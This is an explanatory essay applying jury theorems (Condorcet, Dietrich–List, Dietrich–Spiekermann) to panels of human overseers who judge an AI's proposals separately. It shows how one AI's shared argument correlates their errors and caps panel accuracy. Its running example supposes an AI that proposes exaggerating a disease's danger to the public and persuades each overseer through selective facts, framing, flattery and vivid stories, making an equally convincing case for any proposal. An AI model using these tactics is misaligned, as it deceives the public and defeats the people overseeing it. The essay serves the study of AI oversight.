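# Correlated errors among overseers persuaded separately by the same AI system

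## What is a panel of separate overseers meant to achieve?

People who supervise an AI system often have to decide whether to accept something it proposes, does or claims. An organisation can give that decision to several people in the hope that the group will catch mistakes a single person would miss. The group is less likely to do so if its members' errors are correlated, meaning that when one person is wrong, the others are more likely to be wrong too. Talking to each other is a familiar cause of correlated errors, so the usual remedy is to keep people apart. That may not be enough if the same capable AI has argued its case to each of them separately. Political theorists, economists and statisticians studied the underlying problem long before anyone applied it to AI, mostly in relation to juries, committees and electorates.

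Suppose an AI system runs a vaccination campaign for a health ministry. It proposes to overstate the danger of a disease, because more people will then get vaccinated and fewer will die. People disagree about whether it is moral for the ministry to mislead the public this way, so the ministry appoints eleven people to decide. Each spends an hour alone with the AI, which argues that the exaggeration is morally permissible. The eleven never meet, never learn how the others are leaning, and vote by secret ballot. If six or more vote yes, the campaign goes ahead.

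Each of these people is an overseer, someone who decides, or helps decide, whether to accept an AI's proposal, action or claim. Together they form a panel, a set of overseers whose separate judgments the ministry combines into one decision.

### Why keep overseers apart?

The ministry could instead have had the eleven meet and discuss the question as a group. *The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969), which reports on experiments at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, lists three problems with group discussion. Whoever talks most has a large influence on the group, although how much people talk has very little to do with how much they know. Much of the talk, which Dalkey called noise, serves the interests of individuals or of the group and doesn't help solve the problem. People also conform to the group, as the psychologist Solomon Asch had shown in well-known experiments.

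Another danger is that members follow a leader. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013) point out in *Independent Opinions?* that if most members blindly follow one person, the majority is no wiser than that person. Their handbook chapter *Jury Theorems* describes a model of this. Everyone, including the leader, would be right with probability p when judging alone, but each of the others copies the leader with some fixed probability. A very large group still reaches the right answer almost surely if the probability of copying is below 1 − 1/(2p). For people who are right three times in four, this threshold is one third. Above it, the majority of a very large group is wrong whenever the leader is, so the group is right only as often as the leader.

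Two established procedures try to get the benefit of many minds without these effects. McMillan, King and Tully (2016), in *How to use the nominal group and Delphi techniques*, set out both. The nominal group technique brings a small group into one room, ideally no more than seven people, and takes it through four stages:

1. Silent generation. Members spend up to twenty minutes writing down their own ideas, so everyone has a view on paper before anyone speaks.
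2. Round robin. The facilitator goes round the room, taking one idea from each person in turn and recording it word for word. Nobody discusses anything yet, and a forceful member gets no more turns than a quiet one.
3. Clarification. The group talks through what each idea means and may merge similar ones. Members do influence one another here. Organisers usually limit the damage by grouping people of similar status.
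4. Ranking. Each person confidentially ranks a few ideas, often five, and the facilitator adds up the scores. Nobody has to defend a ranking in front of the others.

The procedure thus shields the first thoughts and the final vote, but not the thinking in between.

In the Delphi method, which RAND developed in the 1950s, panel members do not meet. They answer a questionnaire, typically by rating a list of statements on a nine-point scale and adding comments. The organisers then send out a second questionnaire, which shows each member their own earlier rating, the panel's median rating and a selection of the comments, and the members rate every statement again. There are usually two rounds. The organisers decide beforehand what will count as consensus. Under one RAND rule, the panel endorses a statement if the median is 7 or more, unless at least a third of the members rate it at the opposite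 end of the scale.

According to Dalkey, anonymity reduces the influence of dominant individuals, and controlled feedback, in which members receive only a summary between rounds, reduces noise. In his view, taking the median as the group's answer eases the pressure to conform, because members can disagree to the end and every opinion still counts. RAND's current guidance, *RAND Methodological Guidance for Conducting and Critically Appraising Delphi Panels* (Khodyakov, Grant and colleagues, 2023), keeps both the anonymity and the sharing of answers between rounds. Only the first round is fully separate, since afterwards everyone sees the median and often other members' reasons. The ministry's panel is therefore stricter about separation than either procedure, and resembles a Delphi exercise that stops after the first round.

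The early evidence that this works better than an ordinary meeting is suggestive rather than strong. In one of Dalkey's experiments, ten graduate students in two groups of five estimated the answers to twenty almanac-style factual questions. The questionnaire groups came closer on thirteen questions and the discussion groups on seven, a difference that was not statistically significant by itself. In a second experiment, anonymous feedback made the group's median more accurate on eight questions and less accurate on four. Small-group discussion afterwards made it more accurate on nine and less accurate on eight. Dalkey also cites a forecasting study by Campbell, in which two groups that had used Delphi met to discuss some of their forecasts. Discussion made most of those forecasts worse, but it helped groups that had worked informally from the start.

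### Condorcet's jury theorem

The mathematical case for a panel goes back to a theorem published in 1785 by the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher. In the version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, a group chooses by majority vote between two options, exactly one of which is correct. The theorem has two assumptions.

- Competence: every voter has the same probability p of being right, and p is greater than one half.
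- Independence: whether one voter is right has no bearing on how likely the others are to be right.

It follows that the majority's chance of being right rises as the group grows (through odd numbers, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty.

With three voters, all three are right with probability p³, and exactly two are right with probability 3p²(1 − p). If p is 0.75, each of these is about 0.42, so the majority is right with probability about 0.84. For n voters, the probability that the majority is right is the sum of C(n,k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ over every k larger than n/2, where C(n,k) is the number of ways to pick k voters out of n.

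| Number of voters | Majority right if p = 0.75 | Majority right if p = 0.60 | Majority right if p = 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| 7 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| 11 | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The numbers climb because, when p is above one half, two voters added to a panel are more likely to correct a wrong majority than to overturn a right one. They can change the result only if a single vote separated the two sides, and in that case the existing majority is right with probability p. The new voters correct a wrong majority if both are right, which has probability (1 − p)p², and overturn a right one if both are wrong, which has probability p(1 − p)². When p is 0.75, the first outcome is three times as likely as the second. When p is below one half, the second is more likely, which is why the last column falls.

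On these assumptions, the ministry's panel of eleven is wrong about one time in thirty, although each member is wrong a quarter of the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the further claim, that huge groups are nearly certain to be right, as untenable for almost any real decision, because influences that voters share limit how accurate a group can be, however large it is.

Discussions of the "wisdom of crowds" usually assume conditions much like Condorcet's. The members do better than chance, their errors are independent, and some rule, such as a vote or an average, weights and combines their judgments. Diversity is also a condition because it supports independence, since people who have different information and reason in different ways tend to go wrong on different occasions. When the members estimate a quantity instead of voting, competence means having no general tendency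 to guess too high or too low.

Equal competence matters because adding weaker overseers can make a panel less accurate than its best member. If the ministry has one overseer who is right 90 per cent of the time and adds two who are right 60 per cent of the time, the majority of the three is right only 79 per cent of the time, even if their errors are independent.

### Separate judging and independent errors

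Having several overseers helps because their mistakes can cancel out. Suppose that the eleven overseers also estimate how many lives the exaggeration would save, and that the true figure is 1,000. Each estimate contains a personal error, which may be high or low, and possibly an error that everyone shares. If the personal errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 300, averaging the eleven estimates reduces that standard deviation to about 90. Suppose the AI's figures have also raised every estimate by 400. Averaging doesn't reduce this shared error, because it is the same in every estimate. The panel's average will be near 1,400, and its narrow spread will make the wrong number look well established.

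Dalkey found a similar pattern of shared error among students, without any AI. The students answered the first round of questions without conferring. Dalkey could calculate from the spread of their answers how far off the group's answer would have been by chance if the individual answers had scattered around the truth. The actual errors were clearly larger, because the students had leaned the same way.

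How much a majority vote improves on a single overseer's judgment depends on how correlated the overseers' errors are. Two hypothetical panels each have eleven overseers who are right 75 per cent of the time and never communicate. On the first panel, the errors are independent, so the majority is right 97 per cent of the time and all eleven are wrong together in about one in four million cases. On the second, the same cases fool everybody, so all eleven are wrong together 25 per cent of the time and the majority is no more accurate than a single overseer. Nobody could tell the two panels apart by looking at any single member's record, or by checking that the members had not communicated.

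*Separate judging* means that no overseer's judgment influences another's, which the jury literature calls causal independence. *Independent errors* means that one overseer's error doesn't make another's more likely, which the same literature calls probabilistic independence. Private sessions and secret ballots provide separate judging, but Condorcet's theorem requires independent errors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes inferring the second from the first as a tempting mistake, because even when people never interact, their judgments can still share a cause, such as an argument they have all heard.

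An organisation can have overseers judge separately by keeping them in different rooms, and it can check who spoke to whom. Independence of errors is a pattern across many decisions, and keeping overseers apart does not guarantee it.

Good overseers should often agree because they are all responding to the same truth, so agreement is not in itself a bad sign. In Dietrich and Spiekermann's jury example, one juror's guilty verdict raises the probability that the defendant is guilty, and so the probability that another juror will also vote guilty. Modern statements of the theorem are therefore usually about whether votes are still linked once the right answer is held fixed. If they are, something other than the truth is causing the link.

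### What counts as an error on a moral question?

All of this assumes that the panel can be wrong. It can clearly be wrong about the number of lives saved. But the ministry asked whether the exaggeration is permissible, and some philosophers and political theorists would deny that this question has a correct answer.

Jury theorems require only that something other than the panel's own deliberation and vote settles which answer is correct, which is less than this objection assumes. Moral realism, the view that moral facts hold whatever anyone thinks of them, would meet this requirement. So would some forms of constructivism, on which moral truths arise from people's shared commitments, provided that the construction came before the decision, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it. Dietrich and Spiekermann rule out a view on which the judges' own opinions make an answer correct.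 On that view, the exaggeration would be permissible because the eleven had said so, and even a bad argument from the AI could not lead them into error.

Dalkey took a more practical approach. Executives who list objectives for their company would not accept that any other list was just as good, so they seem to presume that theirs is in some sense correct. Dalkey proposed three tests of that presumption. The judgments should not be capricious, they should converge when members see one another's answers, and similar groups should reach similar results. These tests might show that a value judgment is somewhat stable, but they are poor tests of whether it is right, at least where an AI is involved, because two panels that had heard the same persuasive case might pass them all and both be wrong.

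Someone who doubts that moral truths exist still has reason to worry about errors in the panel's vote, because moral verdicts depend largely on facts, such as whether exaggeration raises vaccination rates or whether the public will find out and stop trusting the ministry. An overseer who accepts a false claim on either point has made a mistake on any view of ethics.

Overseers can also be wrong about what they themselves value. Dietrich and Spiekermann mention a version of the jury framework in which voters can misjudge their own true preferences, so each vote is right or wrong by that voter's own standard. If we apply this to moral judgment, an overseer errs by endorsing something they would reject after hearing the best objections, checking the facts and taking time to think. If eight of the eleven would reject the exaggeration after that kind of reflection, but seven vote for it after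 an hour with the AI, the panel has made a mistake by its own members' standards.

The verdict an overseer would reach on reflection is a less demanding standard than moral truth, but it is harder to define and measure. Two overseers might reach opposite verdicts on reflection without either being wrong, and nobody observes these verdicts directly. It is also unclear what should count as reflection, since ten more hours with the same AI could entrench the original mistake.

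## Why does separation leave the overseers' errors linked?

Private sessions and a secret ballot separate the ministry's eleven overseers from one another, but they have all heard the same argument from the AI. That argument is a common cause of their judgments, meaning a single factor that influences them all. If it is misleading, it can push them all towards the same wrong answer.

Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, explain this with a medical example. Flu can cause both a sore throat and a fever. Neither symptom causes the other, but a patient with a sore throat is more likely than average to have a fever, because a sore throat is a sign of flu. Once a doctor knows the patient has flu, the sore throat gives no further information about the fever. The general rule is the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's common cause principle.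 If two things are correlated and neither affects the other, they have a common cause, and the correlation disappears once we hold that cause fixed.

Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, apply the principle to a panel much like the ministry's. In their example, a government asks its economic advisers in late 2007 whether a recession is coming. It prevents them from communicating and adopts the majority view. The advisers can still be wrong together. They may have read the same figures, which make the banks look healthier than they are, or interpreted the figures with the same faulty theory. Even bad weather could link their errors, if it gives them all headaches that make their forecasts worse.

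Persuasion has the same effect, though this has been disputed. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argued that voters lose their independence only when one votes a certain way because another did, and that persuasion by argument is different. Dietrich and Spiekermann accept that persuasion does not make one vote the cause of another. But a persuasive speech that several voters hear is a cause of all their votes, so it still correlates them. Waldron's point therefore shows only that the ministry's overseers judge separately, not that their errors are independent.

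### What the same AI can supply to every overseer

An AI that argues its case to all eleven overseers can give them several common causes at once:

- **A selection of facts.** The AI might describe five campaigns in which exaggeration raised vaccination rates, and leave out two in which the public found out and stopped trusting health advice. Everything it says could be true.
- **An argument.** Suppose the AI reasons that officials may simplify a message, that simplifying leaves people with an inaccurate picture, and that officials may therefore exaggerate too. If the flaw in this is hard to spot, most overseers will miss it.
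- **A framing.** An overseer who starts from the question "How many deaths should we accept for the sake of strict accuracy?" may end up somewhere different from one who starts from "May officials deceive the public?"
- **A mistake of its own.** The AI need not intend to mislead anyone. An honest overestimate of the lives saved would still reach all eleven overseers.
- **A persuasive technique.** Flattery, a confident manner or a vivid story about one dying child has little or no bearing on the right answer. Any of these can still sway a whole panel if it works on a weakness that most people share.

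Early evidence from forecasting is mixed on how readily people adopt an AI's mistakes. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, put 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, three models from different companies that are now well out of date. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, so an overseer who checked one model's forecast against another's would have gained little. But Spiro found no clear sign that these errors had spread to people on Metaculus, a forecasting website. That result doesn't settle much, because the Metaculus community was considerably more accurate than the models and so had little reason to defer to them, and because the study had only about a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated.

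### Dietrich and List's theorem

In Condorcet's model, each vote responds directly to the truth, as if every juror had found a separate clue at the crime scene and a larger jury therefore had more clues. Dietrich and List point out that real jurors, and arguably the members of many expert panels, all examine the same body of evidence, which doesn't grow when the jury does. The truth influences their votes through that shared evidence. For the ministry's panel, the evidence is everything that the overseers learn from the AI.

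The model has three assumptions:

- The votes depend on the truth only through the evidence. Someone who already knew the evidence could not predict the votes any better by also learning the right answer.
- Given the evidence, the votes are independent. Jurors disagree because they interpret the same evidence differently. One may take the defendant's smile as a sign of innocence, and another may not.
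- Given the evidence, each juror is more likely than not to reach the *ideal verdict*, meaning the verdict of a perfect reasoner who has the same evidence but doesn't know the truth. The probability can vary with the evidence. It might be 0.95 when the evidence is overwhelming and 0.55 when it is confusing.

Dietrich and List call evidence misleading when even the ideal verdict is wrong. In their example, the wind blows an innocent person's hair to the crime scene, and the person has no alibi.

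They prove that, as the jury grows, the majority becomes almost certain to reach the ideal verdict. Its probability of reaching the *correct* verdict approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading.

The proof starts with a fixed body of evidence. The votes then behave like independent tosses of a coin that lands on the ideal verdict with some probability above one half. By the law of large numbers, the share of votes for the ideal verdict settles near that probability as the jury grows, so the majority becomes almost certain to favour the ideal verdict. This is true for every body of evidence the jury might have seen, and therefore on average over all of them, by the dominated convergence theorem, which applies because a probability never exceeds 1. A very large jury is therefore almost certain to reach the same verdict as the perfect reasoner, even when that verdict is wrong.

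There is also a simple formula for smaller juries. Suppose that jurors find all evidence equally easy to interpret. Let r be the probability that the evidence is not misleading, and let M be the probability that a majority reaches the ideal verdict, which comes from Condorcet's formula. Then the majority is correct with probability

rM + (1 − r)(1 − M).

The second term covers the lucky cases in which the evidence is misleading but most jurors misinterpret it. As the jury grows, M approaches 1 and the whole expression approaches r, which is the upper limit on the panel's accuracy. Dietrich and List write that extra jurors allow a group to approximate the ideal interpretation of the evidence, "no more and no less".

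Shared evidence is a harder problem than occasional copying of a leader. A large enough group can overcome such copying, but no number of jurors can correct misleading evidence that they all rely on.

Dietrich and List also show why Condorcet's independence assumption fails here. An observer who knows that a defendant is guilty and learns that the first ten jurors have voted to acquit will conclude that the evidence is badly misleading, and will expect the eleventh juror to acquit as well. If the votes were independent given the truth, the first ten would not help the observer predict the eleventh.

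This model can apply to the ministry's question even though a moral truth doesn't cause an AI to say anything, because the theorem does not require the truth to cause the evidence. Dietrich and List give the example of a defendant who bought a gun two days before the crime. The purchase is evidence of guilt, but the crime can't have caused it. The theorem still holds, provided that the votes are related to the truth only through the evidence.

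A more serious difficulty is that an AI can mislead people without giving them misleading evidence in this strict sense. A perfect reasoner would notice the flaw in the argument about simplifying and ignore the story about the dying child. Most real overseers might do neither. Each would then have less than an even chance of reaching the ideal verdict, contrary to the model's third assumption, and the panel could do worse than the ceiling r. For the ministry, a misleading case is therefore better defined as one that leads most people who hear it to the wrong answer.

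### Holding every common cause fixed

Dietrich and Spiekermann's approach allows for this because it doesn't use an ideal verdict. They define the *problem* that a group faces as the right answer together with all the common causes of the votes. The ministry's problem would include the AI's facts, arguments, framing and tone, and anything else the overseers share, such as a newspaper article they have all read. Once we hold the problem fixed, only private influences still vary, such as one overseer's bad night's sleep. Votes are then independent, as long as no overseer influences another.

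The assumption that votes are independent once some shared factor is fixed is less restrictive than it sounds. *Odds Law* (2026) notes that it follows from a theorem of the mathematician Bruno de Finetti whenever the supply of voters is unlimited and the voters are interchangeable, meaning that swapping them doesn't change the probabilities.

This approach makes the independence assumption reasonable, but it makes the competence assumption harder to defend. An overseer may plausibly be right more often than not over a wide range of questions, but it is much less plausible that this holds for every specific problem, because some problems include a misleading argument. Holding more facts fixed makes independence more plausible and competence less so, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the fundamental tension between the two assumptions.

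The tension is easy to overlook because each assumption is reasonable on its own. Dietrich (2008), in *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified*, illustrates the mistake with a panel of judges. Someone defends the judges' competence by pointing out that they are usually right across many cases, then defends their independence by considering a single case with its evidence fixed. The ministry would make the same mistake if it reasoned that Condorcet's theorem applies because its overseers have good records and voted independently once they had heard the AI.

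The ministry can't solve this problem by checking whether the case it faces is misleading. Dietrich points out that an observer can often tell which answer the circumstances favour, and so how most people will vote. But to tell whether most voters are probably right or probably wrong, the observer would already need to know the right answer, and the panel would then be unnecessary.

How well a panel can do therefore depends on how often its members face a misleading problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two theorems on this point, both of which assume that votes are independent once we fix the relevant facts.

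The Conditional Jury Theorem adds the assumption that every voter is more likely to be right than wrong, whatever those facts are. Accuracy then rises with group size and approaches certainty, as in Condorcet's original theorem. For the ministry, the assumption would hold only if the AI never presented a misleading case.

The Competence-Sensitive Jury Theorem, which Dietrich and Spiekermann proved, allows for misleading cases, but a voter's accuracy must be at least as likely to lie a given distance above one half as the same distance below it. For example, an overseer must face problems on which they have a 70 per cent chance of being right at least as often as problems on which they have a 30 per cent chance. The majority's accuracy then rises with the size of the group (or, in exceptional cases, stays level). It approaches the probability that the problem is easy, meaning that each voter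 is more likely right than wrong, plus half the probability that each voter's chance of being right is exactly one half. If the economic advisers face easy problems 80 per cent of the time and difficult ones the other 20 per cent, the accuracy of a very large group of them approaches 0.8.

Without the requirement about helpful and misleading cases, adding people can make a group less accurate. In one of Dietrich and Spiekermann's examples, half of all problems are easy and half are difficult, and each voter is right with probability 0.99 on the easy ones and 0.49 on the difficult ones. A single voter is right 74 per cent of the time. A very large group is right only about half the time, because its majority is almost always right on the easy problems and almost always wrong on the difficult ones. But accuracy falls slowly as the group grows, and a group of about a thousand would still be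 right 63 per cent of the time.

### A panel with a ceiling of 0.9

Suppose that the AI's case is sound with probability 0.9, and that each overseer who hears a sound case is right with probability 0.8. With probability 0.1 the case is misleading, and each overseer is then right with probability 0.3. Once we fix the case, the overseers' errors are independent. Each overseer is right with probability

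0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75.

If their errors were fully independent, eleven overseers with this record would reach the right answer with probability 0.966. To find the real figure, we work out the majority's accuracy for each kind of case and then take the weighted average. With eleven overseers, the majority is right with probability 0.988 when the case is sound and 0.078 when it is misleading, so the panel is right with probability

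0.9 × 0.988 + 0.1 × 0.078 = 0.897.

| Number of overseers | Majority right if the case is sound | Majority right if the case is misleading | Majority right overall | Majority right if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.300 | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| 3 | 0.896 | 0.216 | 0.828 | 0.844 |
| 5 | 0.942 | 0.163 | 0.864 | 0.896 |
| 11 | 0.988 | 0.078 | 0.897 | 0.966 |
| 19 | 0.998 | 0.033 | 0.902 | 0.991 |
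| 101 | over 0.999 | under 0.001 | 0.900 | over 0.999 |

The shared case makes the panel of eleven wrong about 10 per cent of the time instead of about 3 per cent. Misleading cases cause 28 per cent of a single overseer's errors but about 90 per cent of the panel's. The majority vote removes most of the errors that individual overseers make on sound cases, but leaves those that the AI's case causes.

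The ministry might not notice the problem by comparing overseers two at a time. Any one overseer is wrong 25 per cent of the time, rising to only 34 per cent when a colleague is wrong on the same question. People may not correct for such a link even when they could. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) cites experiments in which individuals and small groups often treated correlated signals as if they were independent.

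The panel's overall accuracy rises slightly above 0.9 at fifteen overseers, peaks at about 0.902 with nineteen, and then settles back to 0.9. It passes 0.9 because the majority in a moderate-sized panel is occasionally right by luck on a misleading case, which happens less often in larger panels. The example doesn't meet the requirement of the Competence-Sensitive Jury Theorem, because overseers sometimes have an accuracy of 0.3 but never one of 0.7. Dietrich and Spiekermann showed that the rise is steady when the two accuracies are equally far above and below one half. If the overseers in this example were right with probability 0.2 instead of 0.3 when misled, the panel's accuracy would rise toward 0.9 without passing it.

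This ministry would therefore gain less from adding overseers than from making misleading cases rarer. Going from eleven overseers to 101 raises the panel's accuracy by 0.003. Halving the probability of a misleading case, from 0.1 to 0.05, would raise the accuracy of the existing eleven to 0.943.

### What the model leaves out

In the example, the overseers know nothing that could protect them from a misleading case. Dietrich and List could set private knowledge aside because courts require jurors to use only the evidence presented at trial. The ministry has no such rule, and an overseer who has worked in public health may remember a campaign that backfired but that the AI didn't mention.

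The overseers' own knowledge helps a large panel much more if it raises their accuracy on misleading cases above one half. If it raised that accuracy from 0.3 to 0.55, a panel of eleven would be right with probability 0.953 and a panel of 101 with probability 0.98, and the probability would approach 1 as the panel grew. If it raised their accuracy only to 0.45, a very large panel would still be right with probability 0.9. People's background knowledge also has common causes, such as the same schooling and news. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that even doctors who each run their own test for a virus have the patient in common, and something unusual about the patient's body could spoil every test.

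Overseers can also question the AI, whereas the jurors in the model only receive evidence. If eleven overseers ask different questions, one of them may uncover the campaigns that the AI left out. That would make the evidence less uniform and might weaken the link between their errors. But the answers still come from the same AI. If it has a ready reply to every obvious objection, it may talk overseers out of sound doubts, and questioning would then make their errors more correlated.

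The model also assumes that nobody has chosen the evidence to influence the jury. A guilty defendant is more likely to fail a lie detector test, for example, so the result gives the jury some information about guilt. An AI seeking the panel's approval can choose what to present. If it can make an equally convincing case for any proposal, acceptable or not, most overseers will vote yes either way. As the panel grows, its accuracy approaches 1 on acceptable proposals and 0 on unacceptable ones, because it approves everything. If nine in ten of the AI's proposals were acceptable, the panel would be right 90 per cent of the time, the same as the ceiling in the example. That accuracy would depend entirely on the quality of the proposals, and the panel would keep approving them if they got worse.

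## How much is agreement among the overseers worth?

The ministry's officials know how the eleven overseers voted, but not whether the AI's case was sound. If nearly all of the overseers agreed, the strength of that support for their answer depends on how often they would have agreed even if the answer were wrong.

### The effective number

A correlation, r, measures how closely two overseers' errors are linked. It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the overseers always make the same error. Suppose that n overseers each estimate a quantity, such as the number of lives saved. Their errors all have variance σ², and every pair of errors has correlation r. The sum of the errors then contains n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of rσ². Averaging divides the total by n², so the variance of the panel's average is

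(σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)r).

If m overseers had independent errors, the variance of their average would be σ²/m. The two panels are equally informative when

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

This is the panel's *effective number*, the number of overseers with independent errors who would be as informative as the actual panel. As n grows, it approaches 1/r but never exceeds it.

If r is 0.5, nine overseers are worth 9/(1 + 4) = 1.8 independent ones, and no panel of any size is worth more than 2. A correlation of 0.5 would arise if the AI's figures gave everyone a shared error with a standard deviation of 300 and each overseer added a personal error of the same size. The variance of one estimate would be 90,000 + 90,000 = 180,000. Averaging nine estimates would cut the personal part to 10,000 but leave the shared part at 90,000, so the total would be 100,000, and the variance would fall only by a factor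 of 1.8.

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied this problem in general and described the upper bounds on what dependent sources can provide as "remarkably low". Recent measurements on AI judges, which are language models that evaluate text, are consistent with this. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences were logically related, and took the majority answer of 100 people as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine worth 2.18 independent judges, while five of them would have been worth 1.96. By a rougher estimate, panels of ten human annotators were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent annotators on three sets of questions. These results show that a moderate correlation is enough to make most of a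 panel redundant, but nobody had tried to persuade the judges of anything, so the figures don't show how closely an AI's argument would link human errors.

### Why r does not settle a majority vote

The effective number describes averages, but the ministry's panel decides by majority vote. In the example with a ceiling of 0.9, two overseers are both wrong 8.5 per cent of the time, compared with 6.25 per cent if their errors were independent. The correlation is therefore 0.12, which gives the eleven overseers an effective number of five. Five overseers with independent errors would reach the right majority 89.6 per cent of the time, almost the same as the actual panel's 89.7 per cent.

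That close match is a coincidence. A panel of 101 has an effective number of 7.8 but is right only 90 per cent of the time, while seven independent overseers would be right 93 per cent of the time and nine would be right 95 per cent. A majority vote fails when more than half of the panel is wrong at once, and the correlation between pairs of overseers doesn't determine how often that happens.

Kaniovski (2008), in *Aggregation of Correlated Votes and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, shows how much room this leaves. Take three jurors who are each right 75 per cent of the time, with a correlation of 0.2 between every pair. Both rows of this table fit that description:

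| Pattern of errors | All three right | Two right | One right | None right | Majority right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors often come in pairs | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Errors come singly or all at once | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

Two wrong votes are enough to make a panel of three reach the wrong verdict, so a third does no further harm. The majority therefore does best when errors are either isolated or shared by everyone, and worst when they come in pairs. It is right less often than a single juror in the upper row, but in the lower row it beats the 84 per cent that three jurors with independent errors would achieve.

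Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found the same thing with AI judges. The ten judges on their main panel had an average correlation of 0.21, making them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges, but they warn that this figure does not predict the accuracy of a majority vote. When errors were concentrated in a vulnerable subgroup of judges, the measured correlation could fall even as majority decisions became less reliable.

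An organisation that doesn't know how its overseers' errors are linked therefore can't be sure that a majority is better than one person. In *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information*, De Oliveira, Ishii and Lin (2023) look for the strategy with the best guaranteed payoff under the worst possible correlation. When there are two possible states of the world and two possible actions, one such strategy is to use a single source and ignore the rest. This standard is extremely cautious and few organisations would want to follow it, but it shows that the case for a panel depends on knowing something about how its members' errors are related.

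### How much correlation can a jury theorem tolerate?

Krishna Ladha proved in 1992 that the conclusions of Condorcet's theorem still hold if the average correlation between voters stays below a certain limit. Kaniovski explains that this limit is lower for larger juries.

Whether the majority of a very large group is almost certain to be right depends on how the correlation between votes changes as the group grows. Berg (1993), in *Condorcet's jury theorem, dependency among jurors*, and Ladha (1995) studied this with urns. Suppose an urn holds three balls marked "right" and one marked "wrong". Each voter draws a ball, votes accordingly, and puts it back with another ball of the same kind. Every voter is right with probability 0.75, but early votes change the mix of balls for later voters, and any two votes have a correlation of 0.2 however many people vote. The majority of a very large group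 is right with probability 0.875, which is better than one voter but well short of certainty. If the voters instead draw balls without putting them back, the majority's probability of being right still approaches 1 as the group grows, as Condorcet concluded.

By de Finetti's theorem, a shared influence such as an AI's argument could produce the urn's pattern of votes among people who never meet, even though the urn seems to describe people who influence one another.

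Pivato (2017), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, gives a condition that covers many voting rules. A large group almost certainly finds the right answer if each voter leans towards it and the average covariance between voters' errors shrinks to zero as the group grows. Covariance is correlation before adjusting for the size of the errors. Some voters' errors can still be strongly linked. For example, if each voter's errors are linked to those of only ten others, almost every pair in a group of a million is unlinked, so the average covariance is tiny.

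An argument that everyone hears correlates the errors of every pair of overseers. In the ministry's example, the average covariance is 0.0225 whether the panel has three members or three million, so Pivato's theorem does not apply. But its condition is sufficient, not necessary. A very large panel can still become almost certain to be right if its members are right more often than not even on misleading cases.

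### What an outsider can infer from unanimity

Suppose five overseers judge a question and all give the same answer. An official who knows only this has to compare the possibility that all five are right with the possibility that all five are wrong. Sasahara and colleagues point out that these two cases look identical from outside.

An overseer who is right 75 per cent of the time is three times as likely to be right as wrong. If five such overseers, whose errors are independent, agree on one of two answers that were equally likely beforehand, the odds in favour of that answer are 3⁵, or 243 to 1.

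With the shared case, we have to add up the two ways in which each outcome can happen. All five are right with probability

0.9 × 0.8⁵ + 0.1 × 0.3⁵ = 0.2952,

and all five are wrong with probability

0.9 × 0.2⁵ + 0.1 × 0.7⁵ = 0.0171.

The odds that the answer is right are therefore about 17 to 1, so the official should be about 94.5 per cent confident in it. If the overseers' errors were independent, that figure would be 99.6 per cent. The chance that the answer is wrong is more than thirteen times what independence would imply, and almost all of it comes from misleading cases.

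The table shows the odds for other numbers of agreeing overseers. In the last column, an overseer who hears a misleading case is right 10 per cent of the time instead of 30.

| Overseers who all agree | Odds if errors were independent | Odds with the shared case | Odds if misleading cases are more effective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 to 1 | 3 to 1 | 2.7 to 1 |
| 2 | 9 to 1 | 6.9 to 1 | 4.9 to 1 |
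| 3 | 27 to 1 | 11 to 1 | 5.8 to 1 |
| 5 | 243 to 1 | 17 to 1 | 5.0 to 1 |
| 11 | 177,147 to 1 | 39 to 1 | 2.5 to 1 |

The overseers may contribute even less than this suggests. Suppose the AI always argues for approval and nine in ten of its proposals are acceptable. The odds that a proposal is acceptable are then 9 to 1 before anybody votes. Five yes votes raise them only to about 18 to 1, because an overseer is almost as likely to say yes to a bad proposal (70 per cent) as to a good one (80 per cent). Most of the official's confidence would come from the AI's record rather than from the panel that was supposed to check it.

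Kohli's nine AI judges all gave the same answer to 319 of 1,000 questions, and 9.1 per cent of those unanimous answers were wrong. If the judges' errors had been independent, about 0.02 per cent would have been wrong.

### Do dependent believers add evidence?

Philosophers have debated the more general question of whether the number of experts who hold a belief should matter to a novice if they all got it from the same place. Alvin Goldman argued in *Experts* (2001) that the number does not matter when the believers are completely dependent on one another. His example is a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru says. Someone who already knows the guru's opinion learns nothing more by counting the followers.

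Goldman's argument uses the probability that a follower agrees with the guru when the guru is right, divided by the probability that the follower agrees when the guru is wrong. If the follower would agree either way, this ratio is 1, and the follower's agreement doesn't change the odds that the guru is right.

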